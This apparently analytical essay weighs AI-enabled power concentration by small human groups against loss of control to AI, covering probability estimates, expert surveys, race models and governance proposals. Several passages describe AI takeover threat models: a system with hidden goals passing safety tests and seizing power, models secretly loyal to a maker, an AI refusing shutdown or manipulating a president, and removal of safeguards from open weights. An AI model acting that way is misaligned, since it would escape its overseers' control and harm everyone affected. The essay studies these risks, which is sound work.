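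In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs make permanence part of their definition. Under it, a small group must gain power through AI, use that power to disempower most people, and entrench it so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result. They add that a society could come to depend so heavily on AI that it could no longer function without the systems that subjugated it.

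Political scientists who study dictators question whether a small group could use AI to gain lasting control. A dictator's most capable helpers are also the most dangerous to him, so he tends to choose loyal but mediocre ones and govern badly. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) explains that AI seems to let dictators avoid this problem by watching subordinates more closely or replacing them. As his title suggests, he doesn't expect this to go smoothly. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) also argue that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression, even though it makes repression cheaper and more precise.

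One of Gunitsky's examples is Zero Trust, a Chinese system that searched government records for signs of corruption. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that the system had caught thousands of officials, but that several local governments had stopped using it, apparently because officials disliked it. A ruler who wants to automate his officials' work needs their help to do it. Current cases like this are weaker evidence about a ruler whose AI is already more capable than his officials.

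A group of 25 rulers could also fall out, as ruling groups often have. AI that followed a dead ruler's instructions would have to apply them to situations he never imagined, and might do so in ways that undermined the regime. Rival states would have strong reasons to resist a world government before it was complete.

All of Hadshar's reasons for thinking a regime could become permanent depend on AI replacing people almost completely. If a regime still needs humans to repair power stations, make chips or command troops, those humans can bargain with it or turn against it. AI much less capable than that might still help a small group take power, and even hold it for decades, without making its rule permanent. The case that AI could make tyranny permanent is therefore a good deal weaker than the case that it could make tyranny easier to establish.

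### What the 23 percent means

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous article published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, estimates a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

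Most of the 23 percent comes from routes that involve a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. In the other, the head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 percent.

A company would find it harder than a president or dictator to gain lasting control, mainly because it has to get past its own government. Officials can see it becoming too powerful and have the means to stop it, including police, soldiers and the power to cut off its electricity. A president or dictator already lawfully commands the police and soldiers, and has some legal authority to demand secrecy, direct public money to a favoured supplier and punish people who refuse to cooperate.

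The overall probabilities are these figures multiplied by the chance that both conditions hold. If superintelligence has an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, and researchers then have a 60 percent chance of solving alignment, that chance is 48 percent. The 23 percent then becomes about 11 percent, and the 8 percent becomes about 4 percent.

| Chance that both conditions hold | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Company leader acting without a government |
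|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | 2% |
| 48% | 11% | 4% |
| 75% | 17% | 6% |

The converted figures leave out any chance that a small group gains lasting control without superintelligence, or with only partly aligned AI. They also leave out cases where alignment fails and AI systems take control themselves.

nonplus describes the 23 percent figure as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model that takes more detailed gut estimates as input. Such models can be very sensitive to their inputs. If a route requires four steps and each has a 50 percent chance, the whole route has about a 6 percent chance. At 40 percent per step, that falls to under 3 percent, and at 60 percent it rises to about 13. Nobody has data that could settle whether the chance of such a step is 40 or 60 percent.

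Other people's guesses also vary widely. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, Kastner (2025) reports that his team put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at 2 to 20 percent, assuming that AI does not take over. The 8 percent falls inside that range, but this is weak confirmation because the two estimates use different conditions and come from people who know each other's arguments. According to Hadshar, some experts worry most about the head of an AI laboratory and others about a head of state.

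The numbers are still useful for comparison. Someone who accepts nonplus's reasoning but thinks every figure is five times too high would still put the chance of permanent rule by a tiny group at around 2 percent, which is too high to ignore. They would also think that routes through a government deserve more attention than routes that rely on a company alone.

### Owning the machines or running the state

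Owning infrastructure is one of several ways to gain this kind of power. Stead and Hobbs list unequal access to hardware alongside unequal access to the best models and the ability to combine AI with something else, such as a government's security forces. They say Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI's ownership data implies 55 percent.

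An owner who tried to rule with chips alone would be in a weak position, because data centres cannot defend themselves. To overcome a government, the owner would need influence over the people or machines that carry the government's weapons. AI models with secret loyalties could in theory provide this, but whoever trains the models could insert those loyalties without owning the data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their machines, yet a chief executive at either would be better placed to try this than a data-centre owner whose chips run other companies' models.

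In fictional accounts of company takeovers, too, a strong company tends to become dominant through a government decision. In Kastner's story, the chief executive gets rid of competitors with the help of government-ordered mergers. In Hadshar's scenario, the government puts all American AI development under a secret council, and an AI company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers.

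Ownership matters most when a head of government allies with an AI company. A president who wanted to misuse AI on a large scale would need a lot of compute, and the fewer people control it, the fewer the president would have to persuade or threaten. Five people have, or nearly have, the votes to decide what happens to 44 percent of the world's AI compute. If a thousand companies owned that compute, many more people could warn the public or refuse to help. The 8 percent figure therefore understates the owners' part in the danger, because it covers only the routes in which a company leader acts without a government.

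Concentrated ownership in the United States plays little part in the other large route, in which an autocratic government gains lasting control. Such a government already commands its country's companies, however many there are. China's main difficulty is getting enough compute, since Chinese companies held at most about 13 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025. To overtake the democracies, China would have to close most of that gap or do much more with fewer chips.

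## Weighing concentrated ownership against loss of control to AI

A small group could rule through AI only if the AI did what the group wanted. Many researchers doubt that it would, and fear loss of control instead. Campaigners against each danger want the attention of the same politicians, journalists and donors, and have often accused each other of worrying about the wrong danger.

### Four positions

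The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, call the concentration of power and wealth in AI companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today". They argue that the companies profit from the idea that controlling their products is the world's most important problem, and that campaigners should reject that idea and organise against the companies' wealth and political influence.

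Schneier and Sanders use "existential" loosely. An existential risk threatens a permanent loss, but voters could in principle reverse the harms they describe, which are inequality, money in politics and AI companies' capture of whole industries. They also think demand for data centres may fall as people run smaller models on their own phones and computers, which would weaken the owners of compute. Their claim makes more sense as a judgement about what deserves attention now than as a forecast of permanent rule.

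Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts loss of control first. In a 2025 book, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if anyone uses present methods to build AI far more capable than people, everyone will die. They say people could not switch such a system off and would get no second attempt. Someone can also put loss of control first while thinking disaster unlikely. *Big bang, low bar* appeals to the general risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A 5 percent chance of extinction may then deserve more attention than corporate abuses that are already happening, because people can still correct the abuses.

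Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, considers AI-enabled coups about as important as an AI takeover and much more neglected. The two could happen in nearly the same way. An AI system with hidden goals passes its safety tests, helps to build its successors and gives them the same goals. The army adopts the successors, and they seize power. This is a coup if a chief executive put the goals there, and loss of control if the goals are the AI's own.

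Others, such as Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, do not rank the dangers by whether humans or AI end up in charge. They count permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe. By this standard, concentrated ownership is an existential risk only to the extent that it makes permanent tyranny more likely.

AI experts disagree among themselves too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked them to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One expert said the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another said that people wrongly rule out catastrophe.

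In an August interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he worried that a handful of companies or people would control AI and leave everyone else without a say (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). He also worries that AI could escape human control, but he thinks fear of this could itself concentrate power, because frightened people may decide to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley takes the remark as a criticism of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants governments to regulate AI more heavily.

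### Warnings that suit the company

Schneier and Sanders's case against talk of superintelligence combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that the companies' warnings are marketing, that they divert attention from corporate power, and that they lead to rules favouring the largest companies.

AI companies can profit from frightening people, because a product that might end the world seems powerful, and customers and investors pay for power. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* similarly argues that when wealthy countries treat AI as an existential risk, more investment flows into the digital economy at poorer countries' expense. Schneier and Sanders give the example of the New York primary in which super PACs linked to OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on AI safety. They think OpenAI's allies were advertising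 American dominance and Anthropic was advertising its caution.

Marketing may explain how companies talk about the danger of losing control to AI, but this explanation is hard to test because it fits almost anything a company might do. If supporting and opposing safety rules both count as marketing, no company could show that it was sincere. A better test is whether people with nothing to sell give the same warning, and many do. Alan Turing said in 1951, long before AI companies existed, that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's AI possible, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

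A warning that serves a company's interests can still be true. DuPont was once the largest producer of CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. After years of resistance, it endorsed international limits in 1986, when it had a good chance of profiting from substitutes. But scientists had shown with their own measurements that the ozone layer was thinning.

How much weight a company's warning deserves depends on how likely the company would be to give it if there were no danger:

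odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real, and that the company would warn of it 90 percent of the time if it were real and 60 percent of the time if it were not. The warning should raise your estimate to about 14 percent. If the company would give the warning whether or not the danger were real, your estimate should stay at 10 percent. A commercial motive can make a warning useless as evidence, but it is no reason to think the danger less likely than before. Similarly, Altman's remarks support his company's case against heavier regulation, but they may still be right.

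### Attention for other harms

Many people believe that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyses this argument among others. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A House of Lords committee said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it didn't rule out catastrophe.

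In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Two other groups read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

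The table shows the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so even if none were true, three or four would pass the usual 5 percent test by chance.

| People's rating of | February | May | June |
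|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | n/a | +0.25* |
| AI's ability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | n/a | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | n/a | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | n/a | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one number in the last three rows is negative, whereas most should be if the headlines had distracted people. In May, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. That result narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. People also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, even after reading about existential risk.

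In the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The word "automatically" is important because the experiments measured what people thought after reading a few headlines in one sitting. People can raise their ratings of both kinds of risk at the same time, but a legislature with ten days for hearings on AI has to divide those days between them. Hoes and Gilardi name bias, misinformation and job losses among the present harms that worried people most, so their results offer little direct evidence about attention to corporate power.

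The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026) likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against simple distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

Later studies have not filled this gap. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a talk by Soares at Harvard in March 2026. The median estimate of existential risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50 to 70 percent, and people who knew least about the subject changed their minds most. The survey covered only existential risk, so it can't show whether concern about anything else fell. People who choose to attend such a talk are also unlikely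 to be typical.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children mobilised them most, and messages about existential risk least. This is good evidence for Schneier and Sanders's advice that campaigners should talk about something other than existential risk. It fits less well with their diagnosis that existential risk is a distraction, since a message that moves few people is unlikely to distract many.

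The claim that AI companies' warnings about superintelligence divert institutions' attention from corporate power is plausible, though largely untested. Candidates in the 2026 elections fought over both AI safety rules and data centres, but nobody knows how much attention corporate power would have received without those warnings.

### Rules that favour large companies

Safety rules can protect large companies from competition if complying costs every developer about the same. Suppose a rule costs $5 million a year. Anthropic earned that much about every 40 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, but a start-up with $20 million in annual revenue would have to spend a quarter of it on compliance. The rule would hold back new competitors even if the people who wrote it cared only about safety.

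Legislators can avoid favoring the largest developers by exempting small ones. California's 2025 law on frontier AI puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Leading the Future, a super PAC network with money linked to OpenAI, opposed Alex Bores, who wrote a similar bill for New York. This suggests that such laws don't reliably help the largest developers, since the network's donors would otherwise have had reason to support him.

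Anthropic's behaviour fits the claim better. It supports regulation, and Wheatley reports that in July it declined to endorse open-weight models, which compete with its own models on price. A ban on releasing the most capable open weights would remove some of that competition whether or not it made anyone safer. This is evidence of a motive, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has obtained such a rule.

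In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) are more worried about the opposite problem, that competition gives developers an incentive to press governments for weaker rules or to offer self-regulation that may fail. The same company may oppose rules that would bind it and support rules that would mostly bind its competitors. Each rule therefore needs its own assessment, and a badly designed rule may still address a real danger.

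### What 272 experts thought

Saeri and colleagues compared concentrated power and loss of control on the same scale. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries.

Most questions about each risk went only to experts who said they knew that risk: 80 for power centralization, 125 for misalignment and 120 for dangerous capabilities. "Misalignment" means AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, which people could misuse or the AI could use for its own ends.

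Experts rated each risk by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risks, then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones. All the experts were also asked separately to choose, from the 24 risks, up to three that concerned them most.

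| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With practical measures | Experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18% | 11% | 23.5% |
| Misalignment | 3.44 or less | about 17% | 9% | 21.6% or less |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21% | 12% | 26.8% |

The paper's text does not give an exact severity score for misalignment or the exact share of experts who chose it as one of their top three risks. The limits in the table are based on its falling outside the top five on both measures.

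Only weapons and cyberattacks appeared in more of these experts' top three risks than power centralization did, so the experts did not regard it as a minor concern beside loss of control. If everyone had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have appeared in 12.5 percent of the experts' lists. Power centralization appeared nearly twice as often, though more than three-quarters of the experts left it out.

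The order of the risks is much less certain than the table suggests. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 12 to 25 percent for power centralization and 17 to 26 percent for dangerous capabilities, so the study can't establish which is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Some loss-of-control scenarios also fall under dangerous capabilities, so the misalignment row doesn't measure the full risk of losing control. Adding the rows together wouldn't correct for this because, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) explains, the categories overlap and the risks may affect one another.

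### What counted as a catastrophe

The study defined catastrophe broadly, to include more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, the collapse of democracy worldwide and several other outcomes. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, told the experts to use the highest level that applied to any kind of harm. A loss of $100 billion, the amount that the five hyperscalers and SpaceX invest in about five weeks, could therefore count as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

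Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summed up the leading result as a 20 percent chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons skills or do harm that might cost millions of lives. That overstates what the experts estimated. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments, at least one of which set the threshold for catastrophe at about 800 million deaths, gave probabilities of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. Much of the difference comes from how catastrophe is defined, although experts on a risk also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

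The study's definition of power centralization was also broad. It called the category "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" and included growing inequality as well as the concentration of power among those who own powerful AI. An expert who expected AI to make its owners far richer and everyone else poorer, with elections still free, could have given this category a high probability. The 18 percent is therefore not the chance of a coup or of permanent rule. It can't be compared with nonplus's estimate of 23 percent for rule by fewer than 25 people, which also assumes aligned superintelligence and covers the whole century.

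Commercial interest probably explains little of the experts' concern. Of the 227 who gave a type of employer, 9 worked for a frontier AI company and 102 worked at universities. But people who find AI frightening may be more likely to specialise in its risks, as these experts did, or to volunteer for such a survey. The experts also disagreed most about the risks with no historical record, including power centralization and misalignment.

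The experts considered companies that supply computing power or data to be among the least exposed to AI's risks, and they considered AI users extremely vulnerable to power centralization. If they are right, the owners of computing power have less reason than most people to prevent that centralization.

### How the chances depend on alignment

Better alignment makes an AI takeover less likely, but a small group that wants to rule through AI needs alignment to work. Suppose that superintelligence has an 80 percent chance of arriving this century. If alignment fails, there is a 50 percent chance that AI takes control. If it succeeds, there is a 23 percent chance that a tiny group does, by nonplus's estimate.

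| Chance of solving alignment | AI takes control | A tiny group takes control | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 6% | 34% |
| 60% | 16% | 11% | 27% |
| 90% | 4% | 17% | 21% |

The 50 percent figure is an assumption for the example, and a different figure would change the numbers considerably, but the pattern would hold for a wide range of assumptions. Better alignment reduces the total danger and increases the share of the remaining danger that comes from people. Two people who agree about politics and the ambitions of chief executives may therefore disagree about which danger is greater only because one expects alignment to be harder.

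### Harm that people can undo

The case for ranking loss of control above concentrated ownership is strongest when the risks are judged by whether people could recover. Loss of control could lead to extinction, which is permanent. Even if an AI ruled without killing everyone, it would not age, and its copies might have less reason to betray each other than human rulers do. A small group of people in power would still have to manage their quarrels and succession.

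Permanent human rule requires a regime far more stable than any in history. If a regime has a 10 percent chance of falling in each decade, it has a 35 percent chance of lasting a century (0.9¹⁰) and about a 0.003 percent chance of lasting a thousand years (0.9¹⁰⁰). To have a 90 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, its risk of falling would have to be about 0.1 percent per decade. AI might make that possible, but a regime that only made revolt ten times harder would still probably fall within a thousand years.

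Today's concentrated ownership is the easiest of these conditions to reverse. Legislatures can tax the companies and courts can break them up, as the Supreme Court did with Standard Oil. It is also far more certain than either kind of takeover, because it has already happened. Schneier and Sanders are comparing a present, correctable harm with a possible, irreversible disaster, and much of the disagreement about priorities comes from how people weigh the certainty of the harm against the permanence of the disaster.

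Concentrated ownership weighs more heavily in this comparison if it leads to permanent rule by the owners. As AI replaces workers, officials and soldiers, the public may lose its means of correcting them. Anyone who thinks this is likely has a reason to act on ownership early, even if they consider an AI takeover the worse outcome.

### Rule by people or by AI

Many people would prefer a human tyrant to an AI one. Even a cruel dictator has some ordinary human wants, and he probably wants other people around. He might become kinder with age or leave power to someone better. An AI whose goals had nothing to do with human welfare might have no use for people and kill them to free land and energy.

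Davidson has argued that if one person took over the world, the result might be worse than AI rule. One reason to think so is that developers train AI systems to be honest and considerate, and a system that escaped control might keep some of those traits. People who seize power are likely to be more ruthless than average. They may also want revenge or enjoy cruelty, whereas an indifferent AI would gain nothing from making anyone suffer.

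Whether rule by a small group of people would be better than rule by AI depends partly on what AI rule would be like. If it meant human extinction, human rule would be better for anyone who thinks a bad life under a dictator is worth living and hopes that a later generation might be free. If it meant a fairly considerate AI that refused to give up power, many human dictators would be worse. A person's country could also matter, because a small group might look after its own citizens and neglect everyone else, who would have no votes and nothing the group needed.

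The comparison has an uncomfortable implication, because a human takeover might prevent an AI takeover by ending the race between developers. Suppose that human rule would destroy 10 percent of the future's value and AI rule all of it. Let *q* be the chance of an AI takeover if no human takes over first, and suppose that a human takeover multiplies this chance by *r*. The expected losses are:

with a human takeover: 0.1 + 0.9*rq*

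without one: *q*

If a human takeover removed the danger (*r* = 0), it would reduce the expected loss whenever *q* was above 10 percent. If it halved the danger (*r* = 0.5), *q* would have to exceed 18 percent. If it left the danger unchanged (*r* = 1), it would always increase the expected loss.

There are good reasons to doubt that *r* would be close to zero. A plotter would have to trust AI to seize power and could not easily have people monitor it, since most people would oppose him. That would give a disloyal AI an excellent opportunity to betray him. Rival countries might also continue the race unless the plotter's country was already far ahead. If the AI did hand over power as instructed, that would suggest it was fairly well aligned to begin with, and that the coup had prevented a smaller danger than the plotter feared.

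The two kinds of takeover could also be hard to tell apart. A misaligned AI might help a president seize power and leave him in office while he was useful, for example in dealings with other governments. He would believe he was in charge until the AI no longer needed him. Classifying this outcome as "human rule" would make human rule look safer than it is.

### Where extra effort helps

The Delphi experts estimated that practical measures would reduce the chance of catastrophe from misalignment by nearly half and from power centralization by about two-fifths. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* quotes an expert who calls power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to gain from it. But the study did not specify the measures or collect estimates of their cost, so some experts may have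 imagined a few safety tests and others a new competition law.

Davidson's claim that AI-enabled coups are neglected matters because the first people to work on a problem usually achieve more than later ones. Suppose that coups and AI takeover are equally likely, that a coup is a tenth as bad as a takeover, and that an extra person's contribution is inversely proportional to the number already working on the problem. If 1,000 people work on AI takeover and 50 on coups, an extra person does twice as much good by working on coups. If the number working on coups is 500 instead, an extra person does five times as much good by working on AI takeover.

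This argument gives less support to Schneier and Sanders's priorities. Many competition lawyers, trade unions and election reform campaigners already work on corporate power, while few people study how to detect whether an AI system is secretly loyal to its maker.

Several measures would reduce both dangers. An audit of a model for hidden goals could find goals the AI developed itself or goals a chief executive had put there. Better security makes it harder for an AI to escape and for an insider to tamper with its training. Monitoring what AI systems do inside a company can reveal a misaligned system, or an executive using a system loyal to them, if someone other than the executive sees the results. Developers can also tell outsiders what their most capable systems can do, so that neither danger grows unnoticed.

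Obedience is a harder case because it can reduce one danger and increase the other. An AI that always did what its operator said would be unlikely to seize power for itself, but it would be ideal for someone planning a coup. An AI that refused illegal orders would be less useful to a plotter, but if its judgement were bad, it might also refuse a legitimate order to shut down. Developers could train models to refuse to help with a seizure of power but always accept shutdown. This would reduce the conflict without removing it, since a plotter might gain the authority to shut down systems that obstructed him.

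Some developers also train versions of their models without the usual refusals, so they can test what the models can do. Those versions would be the most useful to a plotter inside the company. Developers could make them only for particular tests and delete them afterwards.

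## Whether few owners or many make AI safer

A government that mainly feared losing control to AI might prefer a handful of frontier developers, because it could inspect them closely and bring them all into one agreement. If it were more worried about the owners' power, it might prefer dozens, so that none could dominate and competitors could check each one's claims. But with dozens of developers, a dangerous model could leak from more places, and more companies might rush development.

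### Agreement among a few

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Six companies signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Such agreements are easier to reach and to keep when fewer companies are involved. If each company independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all six keep it is 74 percent. With thirty companies, it would be 21 percent.

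The companies gave up little by signing, however. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The six companies' agreement to terms that demanded little of them is weak evidence that they would agree to slow down.

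A serious agreement would also conflict with competition law, which generally forbids rivals from jointly holding back their products. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support for this reason. The law has a good purpose, because companies that can agree to delay a dangerous model can also agree to keep prices high or newcomers out.

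### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study how competition affects caution. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

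Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone's skill is public, the best team leads the second by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader takes every precaution, the second team can win by reducing its safety to just under 0.8. That win is worth almost 0.8 to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.5. To prevent this, the leader has to reduce its own safety to 0.4. The second team could then win only by going below 0.2, which would be worth no more to it than letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). The race ends with a 60 percent chance of disaster, although both teams would have preferred a safer race.

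In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

When teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own, they all choose the same safety level, *s*. Reducing *s* by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. The reduction also adds a risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so teams choose a lower safety level as the number of teams, *n*, grows.

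The table shows the chance of disaster when enmity is 0.5, calculated from the model's formulas. At *µ* = 2, the widest possible gap in skill is worth twice as much as dropping all precautions, and at *µ* = 4 it is worth four times as much.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Two teams, *µ* = 2 | Five teams, *µ* = 2 | Two teams, *µ* = 4 | Five teams, *µ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
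| Nobody's skill | *µ*/(*en*) | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own skill | own skill/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 19% | 44% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's skill | lead/*e* | 23% | 45% | 12% | 27% |

Adding teams usually raises the danger, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four opponents than against one. With these numbers, five teams are safer than two once *µ* exceeds about 3.8.

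Reducing enmity between teams can make the race nearly as safe as reducing their number, without giving anyone more power. With public skills and *µ* = 2, going from five teams to two cuts the risk from 45 to 23 percent, while keeping all five and halving their enmity cuts it to 27 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

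### How well the model fits today's companies

Developers keep their unreleased models secret, but they can test each other's released models within hours, so their knowledge is closest to the theoretical model's public case, in which extra teams always raise the danger. They also face competitive pressure much like the pressure the theoretical model assumes. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

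Other assumptions fit the real industry badly. Developers differ greatly in compute, and an American company may mind losing to a Chinese one more than to another American one. There is also no single winner at present, since several developers earn billions of dollars while trading the lead every few months. A single winner becomes more realistic if self-improving AI gives the first company a lead that others can't close.

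The model may also overstate how careful companies are, because the teams in it know exactly how dangerous each shortcut is. But some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, so precautions don't always slow a company down.

The model leaves out what the winner does with its power, which is its most important omission for the debate about ownership. A team without rivals would take every precaution and count as perfectly safe in the model, even if it then used its AI to rule everyone else.

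### One national project or several

Some people want to merge the leading Western developers into a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how this would affect racing, security and power.

A merger of Western AI companies would end the race between them. But government rules could also slow that race, and companies sometimes compete to look safer. Pooling compute might give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might pool its own resources in response, and a president who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to pause.

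A single merged AI project could be more secure because it would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government. It would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would try harder to steal from it. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China.

Merging AI projects into one would mostly increase the risk of concentrated power. Fewer experts outside the merged project would be able to expose wrongdoing or discover that somebody had made its AI secretly loyal to them. With no competitor forcing it to sell its best models, the project might leave everyone else with worse ones. It would also work more closely with the government, which is led by a single president. Designers could add checks, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But the project could later abandon such a policy, whereas a company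 facing competitors cannot simply decide to stop having them.

Forethought concludes that merging would probably do more harm than good, but stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain. It depends on Forethought's view that a merger would do little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Someone who thinks takeover is likely, and that racing between American companies is a main cause, could accept all of Forethought's points about power and still favour one project.

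Even if several AI projects exist, one could pull far ahead of the others. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI could determine what happened next for the whole world. That project would decide for itself whether to share power. In that case, competition would be a safeguard only while the other projects stayed close behind.

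### An international project

A project shared by several governments might reduce racing without giving one country all the power. Forethought's working note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively calls this the most desirable feasible option. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a precedent, Intelsat, which governments set up in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite network.

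Under the plan, the United States and eight other founders would ban frontier training outside the project and pay one or more companies to build AGI inside it. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, but would need the support of at least five other founders to pass one.

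Voting rules do little to protect the other members if one member can seize the data centres. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, so the plan gives the leaders of every founding country access to a kill switch. It also splits the encrypted model weights among the founding countries, if that is technically possible, so that none of them could run the models alone.

These safeguards are better than a promise, but they would have to work against a government that had prepared to get around them. The plan also calls for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that the project is decisively ahead. Its author accepts that this would bring AGI sooner in return for more ability to stop and start. If the members fell out after building it, they would have brought the danger forward and lost that ability. The author also lists bureaucracy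 and abuse of power as reasons for hesitation, and is not confident that the project would be better than well-regulated private companies.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models reduce people's dependence on a few owners more than almost anything else does, but they are also the hardest to control. A developer that releases weights cannot withdraw them, see who uses them or fix flaws in copies already downloaded. Users can also remove the safeguards. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) describes doing this to one of Meta's models for less than $200.

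The owner of a closed model can at least respond to misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the targets. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no company could have done either.

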